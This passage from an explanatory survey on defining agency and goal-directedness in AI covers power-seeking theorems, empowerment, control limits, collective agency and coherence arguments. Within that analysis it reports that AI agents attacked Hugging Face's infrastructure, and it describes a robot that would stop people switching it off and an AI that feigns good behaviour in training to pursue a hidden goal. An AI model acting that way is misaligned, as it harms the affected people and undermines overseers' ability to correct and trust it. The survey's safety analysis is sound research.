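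We also learn little about any actual agent by rearranging reward functions. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder. If we shuffle his values among the four options, a crime comes out best in three quarters of the arrangements. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values come from his upbringing and moral learning, not from shuffling. For the same reason, raising the guaranteed share from a half to three quarters doesn't answer his objection.

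*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises an objection called the Dreamland problem. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can wander forever but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room has two, the argument about rearrangements favours Dreamland in about 98% of cases. One could accept this result, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would see the 100 states as much the same and value them alike. But then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

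I think this is what the Dreamland problem establishes: the theorem's practical meaning depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they suspect it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards in training would give an advanced agent different internal goals, so that most rewards would produce an agent that tends to seek power. Thorstad replies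 that this claim needs a separate argument.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how training affects a system's goals, which none of these theorems model. Thorstad is optimistic. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, since a model may not act with real tools as it says it would in a hypothetical. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure in 2026 did so even though they could probably have explained why it was wrong.

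### Having influence and using it

Empowerment requires no goal, and power averages over many goals. Neither indicates whether a system will use its influence. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish potential empowerment, the control an agent could exert, from effective empowerment, the control its policy does exert. A hiker on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down. The hiker's effective empowerment comes from actually taking different trails to different places.

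An agent that maximises potential empowerment will seek more of it. In one simulation, an agent starts in a hallway near a key that opens up other areas. It has no task that requires the key, but it fetches the key and then moves to the middle of the room, from which it can reach the most places.

Under this distinction, a dormant system has high potential empowerment and little or no effective empowerment. But a low effective score does not mean that a system is safe. A machine that always carries out the same destructive plan would score zero while doing enormous damage, because mutual information depends on variation and the machine's actions never vary.

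### Plasticity

Early calculations of empowerment assumed that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces how later definitions relaxed this assumption. Philippe Capdepuy allowed the agent to respond to what it observes along the way, using a quantity called directed information, which separates the influence of actions on observations from the influence of observations on actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, generalised this quantity to any stretch of time.

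They also defined the reverse quantity, plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. Because the agent and its environment exchange signals symmetrically, the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If the environment doesn't respond to the agent's actions, the agent has zero empowerment, however capable it is.

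The result is useful for thinking about indirect influence. If the environment is a person reading a chatbot's messages, the chatbot's influence over the person's replies equals the person's responsiveness to the chatbot. One could reduce this influence by restricting the chatbot or by making the person harder to sway.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximise both quantities over the same period, because their sum has an upper limit. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse learns the most and controls nothing. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely with the lever, so the light gives it no new information.

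One speculative proposal is that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. If empowerment means the influence a system has under a single fixed policy, this would exclude every deterministic program, even a superb chess engine. For the proposal to work, empowerment probably has to mean the influence a system could have across different policies. The proposal also leaves out goals and optimisation.

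## Do optimisation and influence together make an agent?

A system needs some optimisation and some influence to steer the world. This suggests that agency requires both, but it doesn't show that they are enough. A thermostat has a little of each, but most people would hesitate to call it an agent.

### Why each ingredient needs the other

Suppose a system can bring about any one of eight outcomes, all equally likely if nothing were steering. The uncertainty about the result, measured as entropy, is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits. We can measure steering by how many of these bits the system's way of choosing removes. A system that always picks its favourite outcome removes all 3, while one that picks at random leaves the eight outcomes equally likely and removes none. If only one outcome is reachable, there is no uncertainty to remove, so even a system that always picks its favourite steers by 0 bits.

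Extra options let a better chooser steer more. Doubling the number of outcomes from eight to 16 gives the perfect chooser a fourth bit but adds nothing for the random chooser. A mediocre chooser that can only tell the better half of its options from the worse half steers by 1 bit, whether it has eight options or a thousand. Optimisation and influence are therefore what economists call complements, because each adds more when there is more of the other. Judging how much a new tool adds to a system's agency requires knowing how well the system would use it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a formal measure, also depends on influence, since it is zero when a system's decisions have no causal effect on the outcome in question.

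Yudkowsky's score would give the random chooser about 1.1 bits on average, because it sometimes gets a good outcome by luck. Entropy avoids this but doesn't take preferences into account, so a jammed machine that always produces the fifth outcome also counts as steering by 3 bits. Neither number measures danger. If one of the eight outcomes is a disaster, the random chooser causes it one time in eight without steering at all.

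### A limit on control

The choosers above knew what each choice would lead to. A real controller often has to find out what state the world is in, and Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much this can help:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here X is the state of the system under control, C is the state of the controller, and ΔH is the drop in the entropy of X when the controller acts. ΔH_open is the largest drop the controller could achieve without observing X (open-loop control), and ΔH_closed is the drop it achieves by observing X before acting. I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits the controller learns about the system by observing it. Each bit therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_open.

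A coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a controller can turn it over or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the coin, neither action reduces the uncertainty, so ΔH_open is 0. If it looks, it gains 1 bit of information and can turn the coin over only when it shows tails. The coin then always ends up showing heads, and the controller has removed 1 bit, exactly the limit. But if the controller could swap the coin for another one lying heads up, it would remove the same bit without looking, because the swap gives heads whatever the first coin showed.

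At the other extreme, some chaotic systems have states that become harder to predict whichever action the controller takes. If the uncertainty grows by at least 1 bit per step, the controller must gather at least 1 bit of information per step to stop that growth.

A longer paper on the theorem, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines ΔH_open as the largest reduction in uncertainty that blind control can achieve from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. To see why, imagine a marble that is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Lever A moves the marble from box 2 to box 1 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Lever B moves it from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Pulling either lever blind removes only half a bit. A controller that learns whether the marble is in the first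 two boxes or the last two gains 1 bit of information and can then always get it into box 1. That removes all 2 bits, which is more than the half bit from blind control plus the 1 bit of information. The theorem still holds because lever A can remove a full bit when the marble is equally likely to start in box 1 or box 2, so ΔH_open is 1 bit.

The inequality covers a single round of observing and acting, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous result for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback.

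ΔH_open depends on the available actions, so it belongs with influence. I(X; C) measures the controller's knowledge of the current state, which the two-part account of agency doesn't list separately. The right-hand side is only an upper limit, and a controller with complete knowledge of the state still achieves nothing if it can't change anything. Touchette and Lloyd also point out that reducing entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. The theorem applies to a thermostat as much as to a superintelligence, so we can't use it to determine which of them is an agent.

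### Thermostats, natural selection and markets

Natural selection and markets, like thermostats, seem to combine optimisation with influence. Natural selection has moved living things towards forms that survive and reproduce, and has transformed the planet. A competitive market pushes prices towards the level where supply matches demand, and affects what billions of people make and eat.

One response is to accept all three as low-grade agents. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, recognises a minimal kind of goal-directedness, in which a system seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them when disturbed. This excludes a table and a pocket calculator but would seem to include a thermostat. The response works less well for natural selection and markets, which have more influence than any individual person and arguably optimise more too. If agency were just optimisation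 and influence, they would be among the greatest agents on Earth.

The other response is that something is missing, though people disagree about what. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and active in open environments, but adds that some older software has these properties too. Foster thinks the new feature is a system's ability to generate its own course of action. A Kubernetes operator, a program that manages software across many servers, works like a thermostat: it compares the actual state with the desired state and applies corrections that a developer chose in advance. An agent built on a language model can take a goal in plain English and work out steps that nobody wrote down. Foster concedes that learning blurs this distinction, since a trained program may behave in ways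 its designers didn't foresee, and a language model is itself a fixed function when it runs.

Natural selection produces solutions that nobody wrote down, so it must lack something else. The obvious candidate is foresight, because natural selection can't plan to accept a loss now for the sake of a gain many generations later. A market as a whole doesn't plan either, although its buyers and sellers do.

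Optimisation plus influence may describe what can cause large-scale harm better than it describes what counts as an agent. Natural selection produces antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and markets produce pollution, without anything aiming at either result. So even if agency requires a further ingredient, such as planning, removing that ingredient might not prevent the harm.

### Norms of the system's own

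Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, hold that a genuine agent acts according to goals or norms of its own. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system separates itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by building and repairing its membrane. A gas in a jar fails because the jar sets its boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in a way that the surroundings typically don't. A gliding bird spends little energy, but it steers with slight movements of its wings. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but only the diver set the movement going.
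- Normativity: the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A Parkinson's tremor fails because the movements start in the person but serve no norm of theirs.

A system must meet all three conditions to be an agent. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's need supplies the norm, but the kitten isn't acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it maintains itself, drives its own movement and can fail to stay alive.

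Interactional asymmetry is close to influence, and normativity is close to optimisation, except that the target must be the system's own. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should not model agency with a system that merely optimises an externally fixed function. This rules out the thermostat, whose owner sets the temperature, and probably AlphaGo Zero, whose designers decided that it should win at Go. It doesn't rule out every machine, because the definition doesn't require life, and a self-sustaining pattern of habits might qualify.

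Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency is too strict to serve as a guide to danger. A paperclip maximiser would fail the normativity condition if its goal came from its designers, but it would still convert the world into paperclips. Instrumental convergence brings such a system closer to meeting the definition, because it would act to keep itself running, though only as a means to making paperclips. Barandiaran and colleagues don't expect their definition to suit every legitimate use of the word "agency". They also admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as a system adjusting its interactions rather than ordinary interaction.

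### Longer lists of ingredients

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds on ideas from David Krueger and Max Tegmark to define three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the range of actions a system can take and its freedom to change the world through them. Goal-directedness is the drive to pursue goals, which requires the system to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it in reasoning.

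The two-part account puts both goal-directedness and intelligence under optimisation. Separating them allows for a system that has extensive knowledge but no goals. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a classifier that only learns to match the probabilities in its data. If its designers artificially give one class twice as much weight, the classifier acquires a preference. Bengio and colleagues also deny that a language model trained only to predict human text is goal-directed, although later training or a suitable prompt can give it goals. Dung disagrees, holding that the best way to predict the behaviour of a sufficiently complex model of this kind is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately.

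Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that eliminating any one would prevent most categories of loss of control. This is the same claim as in the two-part account, but with a third component that could be removed. Their proposed Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and few affordances.

Dung's list has five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness, which ranges from the minimal kind described above to choosing actions by the value of their expected results.
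- Autonomy, the ability to start acting without a prompt and to learn new behaviour.
- Efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else as an intermediary.
- Planning, the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal.
- Intentionality, the ability to act for reasons, which may require reflecting on them.

Dung treats goal-directedness as basic. A robot that selects its movements at random can start moving and knock things over by itself, but it isn't an agent because its behaviour has no purpose.

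Efficacy, in Dung's sense, is narrower than influence. A language model that only writes text has none, however many people follow its advice. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move little except their eyes, also lack efficacy, although Dung considers them agents. Bengio and colleagues go further, citing a locked-in person as an example of someone with zero affordances. But Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French journalist with the condition, dictated a book by blinking one eye. A list that counts only direct effects would leave out this kind of indirect influence, which matters when judging a persuasive AI system.

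Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI focuses on systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model accurately represents what the system could gain from having power over people and its surroundings. Carlsmith chose these properties to identify dangerous systems, not to define agency. Strategic awareness connects optimisation and influence, because a system that has it can work out that more influence would help it optimise.

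A fourth list divides an agent into goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity (the ability to act). In this account, these components can come from different sources. For example, a patient might supply the goal of getting well, a doctor the situational awareness and the plan, and a nurse the action.

| List | Closest to optimisation | Closest to influence | What it adds |
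|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Normativity | Interactional asymmetry | Individuality, and norms of the system's own |
| Carlsmith | Agentic planning | Advanced capability, in part | An understanding of what power is useful for |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, planning | Efficacy | Autonomy, and acting for reasons |
| The four features | Goals, planning capacity | Implementation capacity | Situational awareness, and parts in different places |
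| Bengio and colleagues | Goal-directedness, intelligence | Affordances | A distinction between having a goal and having the ability to reach it |

Every list includes something like a goal and an ability to act. Most also break optimisation into several parts, and three mention knowledge or awareness of the world. The two-part account can treat these as parts of optimisation, since a system with no knowledge would optimise badly, but it then doesn't distinguish between several properties that a developer might try to remove.

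### One kind of thing or several?

A natural kind is a category that reflects a real division in the world. "Gold" is one, but "weed" is not, because what counts as a weed depends on what gardeners want. If agency is a natural kind, at most one of the lists can be completely right, but if it is a cluster of separate properties, different lists can be right for different purposes.

Philosophers have mostly started from human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard view on which an agent acts intentionally and its mental states cause its actions. The entry adds that some beings seem to be genuine agents even though they can't act intentionally. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, makes the related objection that starting from human intention makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents.

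Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that agents do share something real. He traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and holds that such systems have a distinctive form of causation in which goals take the place of equilibria. Dung's account supports the cluster view. Apart from goal-directedness, its dimensions are conceptually independent, so a system can score high on one and low on another. Taken literally, "A has more agency than B" is true only if A is at least equal on all five dimensions and higher on at least one, so for many pairs of systems, neither has more. Dung doesn't insist that the account captures the true nature of agency, and also allows it to be read as simply a useful way to compare systems.

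Existing AI systems fit the cluster view better. A chatbot can draft a detailed five-year plan but does nothing until somebody writes to it, while a bacterium acts unprompted without any planning. This gives some hope of removing one ingredient and keeping the rest. But ingredients that are separable in principle might still tend to develop together. For instance, training a system to complete long tasks may also improve its knowledge of its surroundings and of the ways it can act.

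### Agents made of parts

If optimisation and influence can come from different components, a group of components might be an agent even if none of them is one alone. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as a collective agent when we can predict what it does by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They compare a detailed causal model of the individual decision-makers with a simpler one in which the group is a single agent. The simpler model is valid if it gives the same predictions as the detailed one, including when somebody intervenes to change how parts of the system work.

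The first example Jørgensen and colleagues give is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic's only objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses actions to maximise the critic's prediction. Neither part has the actual reward as its objective, and an established method for inferring incentives from a causal graph suggests that neither has a reason to manipulate its surroundings to get more of it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is valid to describe the pair as a single agent that maximises the actual reward. The system can therefore have a goal, and a reason to manipulate its surroundings, that someone examining each part separately would not find.

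They also tested how much collective agency different voting rules create. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one utility function. They compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming that nothing would change.

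| Voting rule | How it works | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 9.3% higher |

A country behaved much like a single agent under the first two rules but not under the third, though the unpredictability of the draw may explain some of that failure. All three rules gave the citizens as a group full control over their country's pollution, but each rule combined their choices differently. Describing each citizen's optimisation and influence separately does not capture that difference.

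Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its components ever change their policies. A non-trivial agent must change its policy in at least some circumstances. They add this requirement because, by their definition, anything with a constant utility function is an agent, since every action is then equally good. The proof assumes that the simpler model covers every relevant intervention and keeps all the detail about what the group responds to.

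Changing a policy is different from reacting to an input. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, but if an electrician reversed the wiring so that the heater cooled the room, the thermostat would keep following the same rule and make the room ever colder. By this standard, which draws on a causal test for agents by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat alone is not a non-trivial agent. The thermostat and the electrician together might be, since the electrician could notice the mistake and fix it. The result therefore doesn't require every part to adapt, or any part to share the group's goal.

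Human organisations already work this way. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* compares the intention-based view of agency with the one Barandiaran and colleagues defend, and argues that only the latter can show that groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents. Whether a group is an agent matters even more for networks of AI systems. The OpenAI agents that coordinated over a message board could do things together that a single agent probably could not.

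Removing either optimisation or influence from a system may not be enough to make it safe. A planner with no tools lacks influence, and a set of powerful tools with no goal lacks optimisation. Connecting them could produce an agent, even though each would have passed a safety check on its own.

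## When is a system goal-directed, and not just describable as having a goal?

Agency requires something like a goal, but people can describe almost anything as having one. They can even say that a river "wants" to reach the sea. If such descriptions were enough, every system would be goal-directed, and nobody could make an AI safe by building it without goals.

### Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

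According to one influential argument, a sufficiently intelligent AI will be goal-directed because it will be coherent, meaning that its choices will not work against one another. Suppose a traveller in San Francisco prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and will pay $50 each time to move to the preferred city. After three trips, the traveller is back in San Francisco and $150 poorer. A more intelligent traveller would presumably notice and fix the problem.

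A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern connects coherence with utility functions. It concerns choices between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. The theorem applies to an agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
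- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one it prefers.

Such an agent chooses as if it gave every outcome a number and picked the lottery with the highest average number, called its expected utility. The argument about AI is that a highly intelligent agent will meet these conditions and so maximise some utility function. If that function is even slightly wrong, the result could be catastrophic.

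In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that maximising "some utility function" is an empty requirement. For any policy π, however pointless, one can write down a utility function that the policy maximises perfectly:

U(h, a) = 1 if π(h) = a, and 0 otherwise.

Here h is everything that has happened so far, a is the next action, and π(h) is the action the policy chooses after h. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch left, then right, then left. It earns 1 for each move that matches the policy, for a total of 3, and any other sequence of three moves earns 2 or less. The robot therefore maximises its reward perfectly, although it isn't trying to achieve anything.

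The construction needs a small change if a system can end its own run. Suppose the policy is to switch off at the first step, but to twitch forever if something keeps the robot running. Switching off earns a total of 1. Staying on gives up that point but earns 1 for twitching at every later step, so departing from the policy scores higher. Awarding nothing after the first departure fixes this.

Knowing that an agent maximises some utility function therefore gives no information about what it will do. The argument that such an agent is dangerous has to assume a much narrower class of utility functions. Shah imagines a utility function that is slightly wrong because it assigns 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he stubs his toe. An agent maximising it might make him stub his toe, but it wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

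Shah argues that the point about the twitching robot also applies to intelligent systems, because a system could have an excellent model of the world, and know how to change it, without this knowledge affecting its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about people, whereas the original argument relied on intelligence alone. Omohundro's case for instrumental convergence doesn't show that intelligence leads to goals either, because it starts by assuming that AI systems have goals.

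### States of the world and whole histories

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, develops the point in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The theorem concerns an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences about choices it will never face. Observers see only the choices an agent actually makes over time. To judge whether those choices are coherent, they first have to decide what counts as an outcome.

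One option is to treat the entire history of the world as a single outcome. The traveller might then like round trips, just as a tourist may pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home. No behaviour is incoherent on this reading, because some utility function always ranks the actual history highest.

The other option is to treat each momentary state of the world as an outcome, which makes the traveller's circuit look wasteful. Ngo objects that the theorem doesn't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time, but accepts that a very capable AI would probably protect its goals from change. Ngo also objects that preferences over momentary states exclude some reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No momentary state of the world would show whether she had succeeded, since records can disappear or be false.

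Finally, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. Most people would ignore these differences, but the theorem allows an agent to care about them a great deal. Observed choices can therefore reveal incoherence only if the observer groups states by the features that people consider important. Ngo concludes that it is better to drop formal coherence and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, but stood by the broad argument.

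### Simple goals and pressure towards coherence

Shah's utility function cannot help predict the robot's behaviour, because writing it down requires already knowing everything the robot will do. "Win at chess" is a short description that helps predict a chess program's moves in new games. Shah expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple.

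*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (Ronny Fernandez, December 2019) defines a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. A robot that always twitches could be predicted by a program that prints "twitch" over and over. It could also be predicted by a program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks whichever ones match the robot's actual behaviour. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate, so the robot isn't goal-directed under this definition. The definition is close to Yudkowsky's requirement that calling something an optimiser should shorten the description of what happens.

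The definition also distinguishes a robot that merely twitches from one whose goal is to twitch. A robot with the goal of twitching as much as possible might protect itself from damage and stop people switching it off, whereas a random number generator connected to some motors would do neither.

The "best way to predict" a system can mean the easiest way for a particular person. Shah points out that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez also offers a standard that depends less on the person, the length of the shortest program that predicts the system. Changing the programming language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount, though that amount could decide the result for very simple systems. Another difficulty is that applying the definition to a new AI design requires working out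 how the system would behave, and anyone who can do that could check directly whether it would turn against people.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but denies that it makes coherence irrelevant. Coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but it can make some kinds more likely. The test is whether an agent's choices fit its actual preferences and beliefs, and an observer can't settle that by inventing a suitable utility function.

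Grace imagines two couples sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they do. In a more realistic example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. If the assistant really prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change, and so do its developers, even though one could also describe it as enjoying agreeing to things.

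Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed, because an agent that stops working against itself will push harder in some direction. Grace doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans remain incoherent despite hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The argument also barely applies to a system with no preferences to reconcile.

The way AI is trained may be a stronger reason to expect it to have goals. Reinforcement learning often scores results, so it will tend to favour policies that don't waste money by going in circles. Shah has since said that deep reinforcement learning is likely, though not certain, to produce strongly goal-directed systems. This is compatible with his objection because the conclusion now depends on how people train AI, not on the theorem alone.

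### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett faced a version of the triviality problem decades earlier. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. A chess program and a thermostat show how they differ.

- The physical stance uses the system's physical state and the laws of nature. One could trace the electrical currents through a chess computer until a move came out, but this would take an absurd amount of work. For a thermostat, one could calculate how a strip of metal bends as the room cools, until it closes a circuit.
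- The design stance assumes that the system works as its designers intended. One could follow the chess program's instructions line by line. With the thermostat, it is enough to know that it turns on the boiler when the room is colder than the setting.
- The intentional stance treats the system as rational, with beliefs and desires. One assumes that the chess program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then looks for its best move. One could likewise say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer.

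The stances suit different purposes. An opponent takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer, a programmer improving it takes the design stance, and a technician who finds it unplugged takes the physical stance. By 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent using the intentional stance can't always predict the exact move, but may narrow a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen sensible ones.

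Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers the objection that this makes everything an intentional system. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot fails for the same reason.

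The thermostat is a borderline case. An engineer can easily predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs, and Dennett calls it about as degenerate as an intentional system can be and still be interesting. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is about temperature only because of what it is connected to. Dennett imagines adding eyes that notice shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose a fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room, and it makes more sense to say that its beliefs and desires are about heat.

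Dennett argues that a system's goals don't depend on its observers being too limited to predict it any other way. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements could have placed the same order for 500 shares. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

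Dennett doesn't specify how much better the intentional prediction has to be, or how to balance accuracy against effort. People also take the intentional stance readily. Users of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what they typed, became attached to it even though it had only a few simple rules. Formal versions of the intentional stance, and a related definition by Vanessa Kosoy, are attempts to replace this judgement with a calculation.

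### Five tests for a definition

A 2021 review of the literature on goal-directedness turned the intuitions that researchers most often relied on into five tests for a proposed definition. The review didn't endorse every intuition, but said that a good definition should deal with each of them.

1. Restricted goals: not every utility function should count as a goal. "Human well-being" should qualify, but "choose actions that start with the letter A" should not.
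2. Explanatory value: supposing that the system has a goal should help people explain and predict its behaviour. The advantage over a mechanical explanation should increase with goal-directedness.
3. Generalisation: a more goal-directed system should adapt better when its surroundings change.
4. Far-sightedness: a more goal-directed system should take account of consequences further in the future.
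5. Efficiency: a more goal-directed system should make faster progress towards its goal, although it needs only a minimal ability to reach it.

A satnav does fairly well on most of these. "Reach the destination quickly" is a simple goal, and it helps us predict the route without knowing how the satnav's software works. The satnav finds another route if a road closes, and its routes are usually efficient. But it doesn't take into account anything that happens after arrival, so it does poorly on far-sightedness.

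The test of generalisation has the broadest support. Psychologists have distinguished goal-directed behaviour from habit for more than 50 years. Goal-directed behaviour is slower and takes more thought but, unlike habit, it adjusts to new circumstances. Someone who drives towards the office on a day off is following a habit, while someone who takes an unfamiliar road because of a flood is pursuing a goal.

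Far-sightedness is mainly a concern of AI safety researchers. A cat chasing a mouse has a goal, even if it never thinks beyond the next minute. These researchers fear that an AI system will gather resources or hide its intentions now to gain something much later, which requires it to consider distant consequences.

The efficiency test separates how directly a system pursues its goal from its ability to reach that goal. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one, and Dennett's approach would attribute the weak player's bad moves to false beliefs about the game. But even the link between goal-directedness and efficiency is open to question, because a quantiliser, which picks at random from among the better actions available, might achieve its goal without pursuing it as efficiently as possible.

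### Ngo's six traits

The five tests mostly describe how a goal-directed system behaves, but Ngo prefers to describe the thinking that produces the behaviour. He objects that the intentional stance depends on already knowing which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about one another, but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters. He thinks Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser is promising but finds its reference to an "explicitly represented" objective unclear, because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents.

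He therefore lists six traits, each a matter of degree.

| Trait | What the system does | How a system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model might represent the world in detail but leave itself out |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answering system might only plan how to divide a question into parts |
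| Consequentialism | Chooses plans by the value of their outcomes | A person might refuse to lie whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent might care only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person's impulses might conflict with their considered aims |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans as circumstances change | One AI might carry out a plan that others made, without being able to revise it |

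A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav is slightly consequentialist because it sends drivers around traffic jams, and most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. An AI that only answers questions could lack planning or consequentialism and still know a great deal. Developers therefore have more options than building a system with goals or one without.

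Ngo doesn't expect the traits to appear just because a system is intelligent. The human visual system processes information in sophisticated ways, but it isn't very goal-directed by itself. In his view, training has to select for the traits, and a complex training environment may well do so, because agents that plan ahead will usually score better there. Large-scale goals could also develop from small-scale training. Evolution didn't select people for caring about events centuries in the future, but some people devote their lives to them.

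An AI could have all six traits without seeking power. If its goal were to remain subordinate to people, for example, it might never try to gain influence over them.

### Behaviour or internal structure?

Definitions based on behaviour go back at least to the 1940s, when early cybernetics researchers tried to explain goals through patterns in what systems do. Definitions based on internal structure depend on how a system chooses its actions. The two approaches require different evidence and classify some systems differently.

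| | Behavioural definitions | Internal-structure definitions |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system goal-directed | Supposing it has a goal helps predict what it does | It evaluates possible plans or outcomes and chooses its actions accordingly |
| Supporters | Dennett, Fernandez | Hubinger and colleagues, Ngo |
| Evidence needed | Its behaviour in varied situations | Its internal workings, or how training produced them |
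| Thermostat | Goal-directed to a very small degree | Not goal-directed |
| Twitching robot | Not goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
| AI that conceals its goal | Observers may attribute the wrong goal until it acts | Inspection could reveal the goal in principle |
| Main difficulty | Deciding what counts as a better prediction | Deciding what counts as representing a goal |

Deception is the most serious problem for the behavioural approach. If an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later, the goal of being helpful may predict everything anyone has seen it do. It would behave differently in other situations, but developers can't test them all. Definitions based on internal structure avoid this problem in theory, but to apply them, researchers must be able to recognise a goal inside a neural network.

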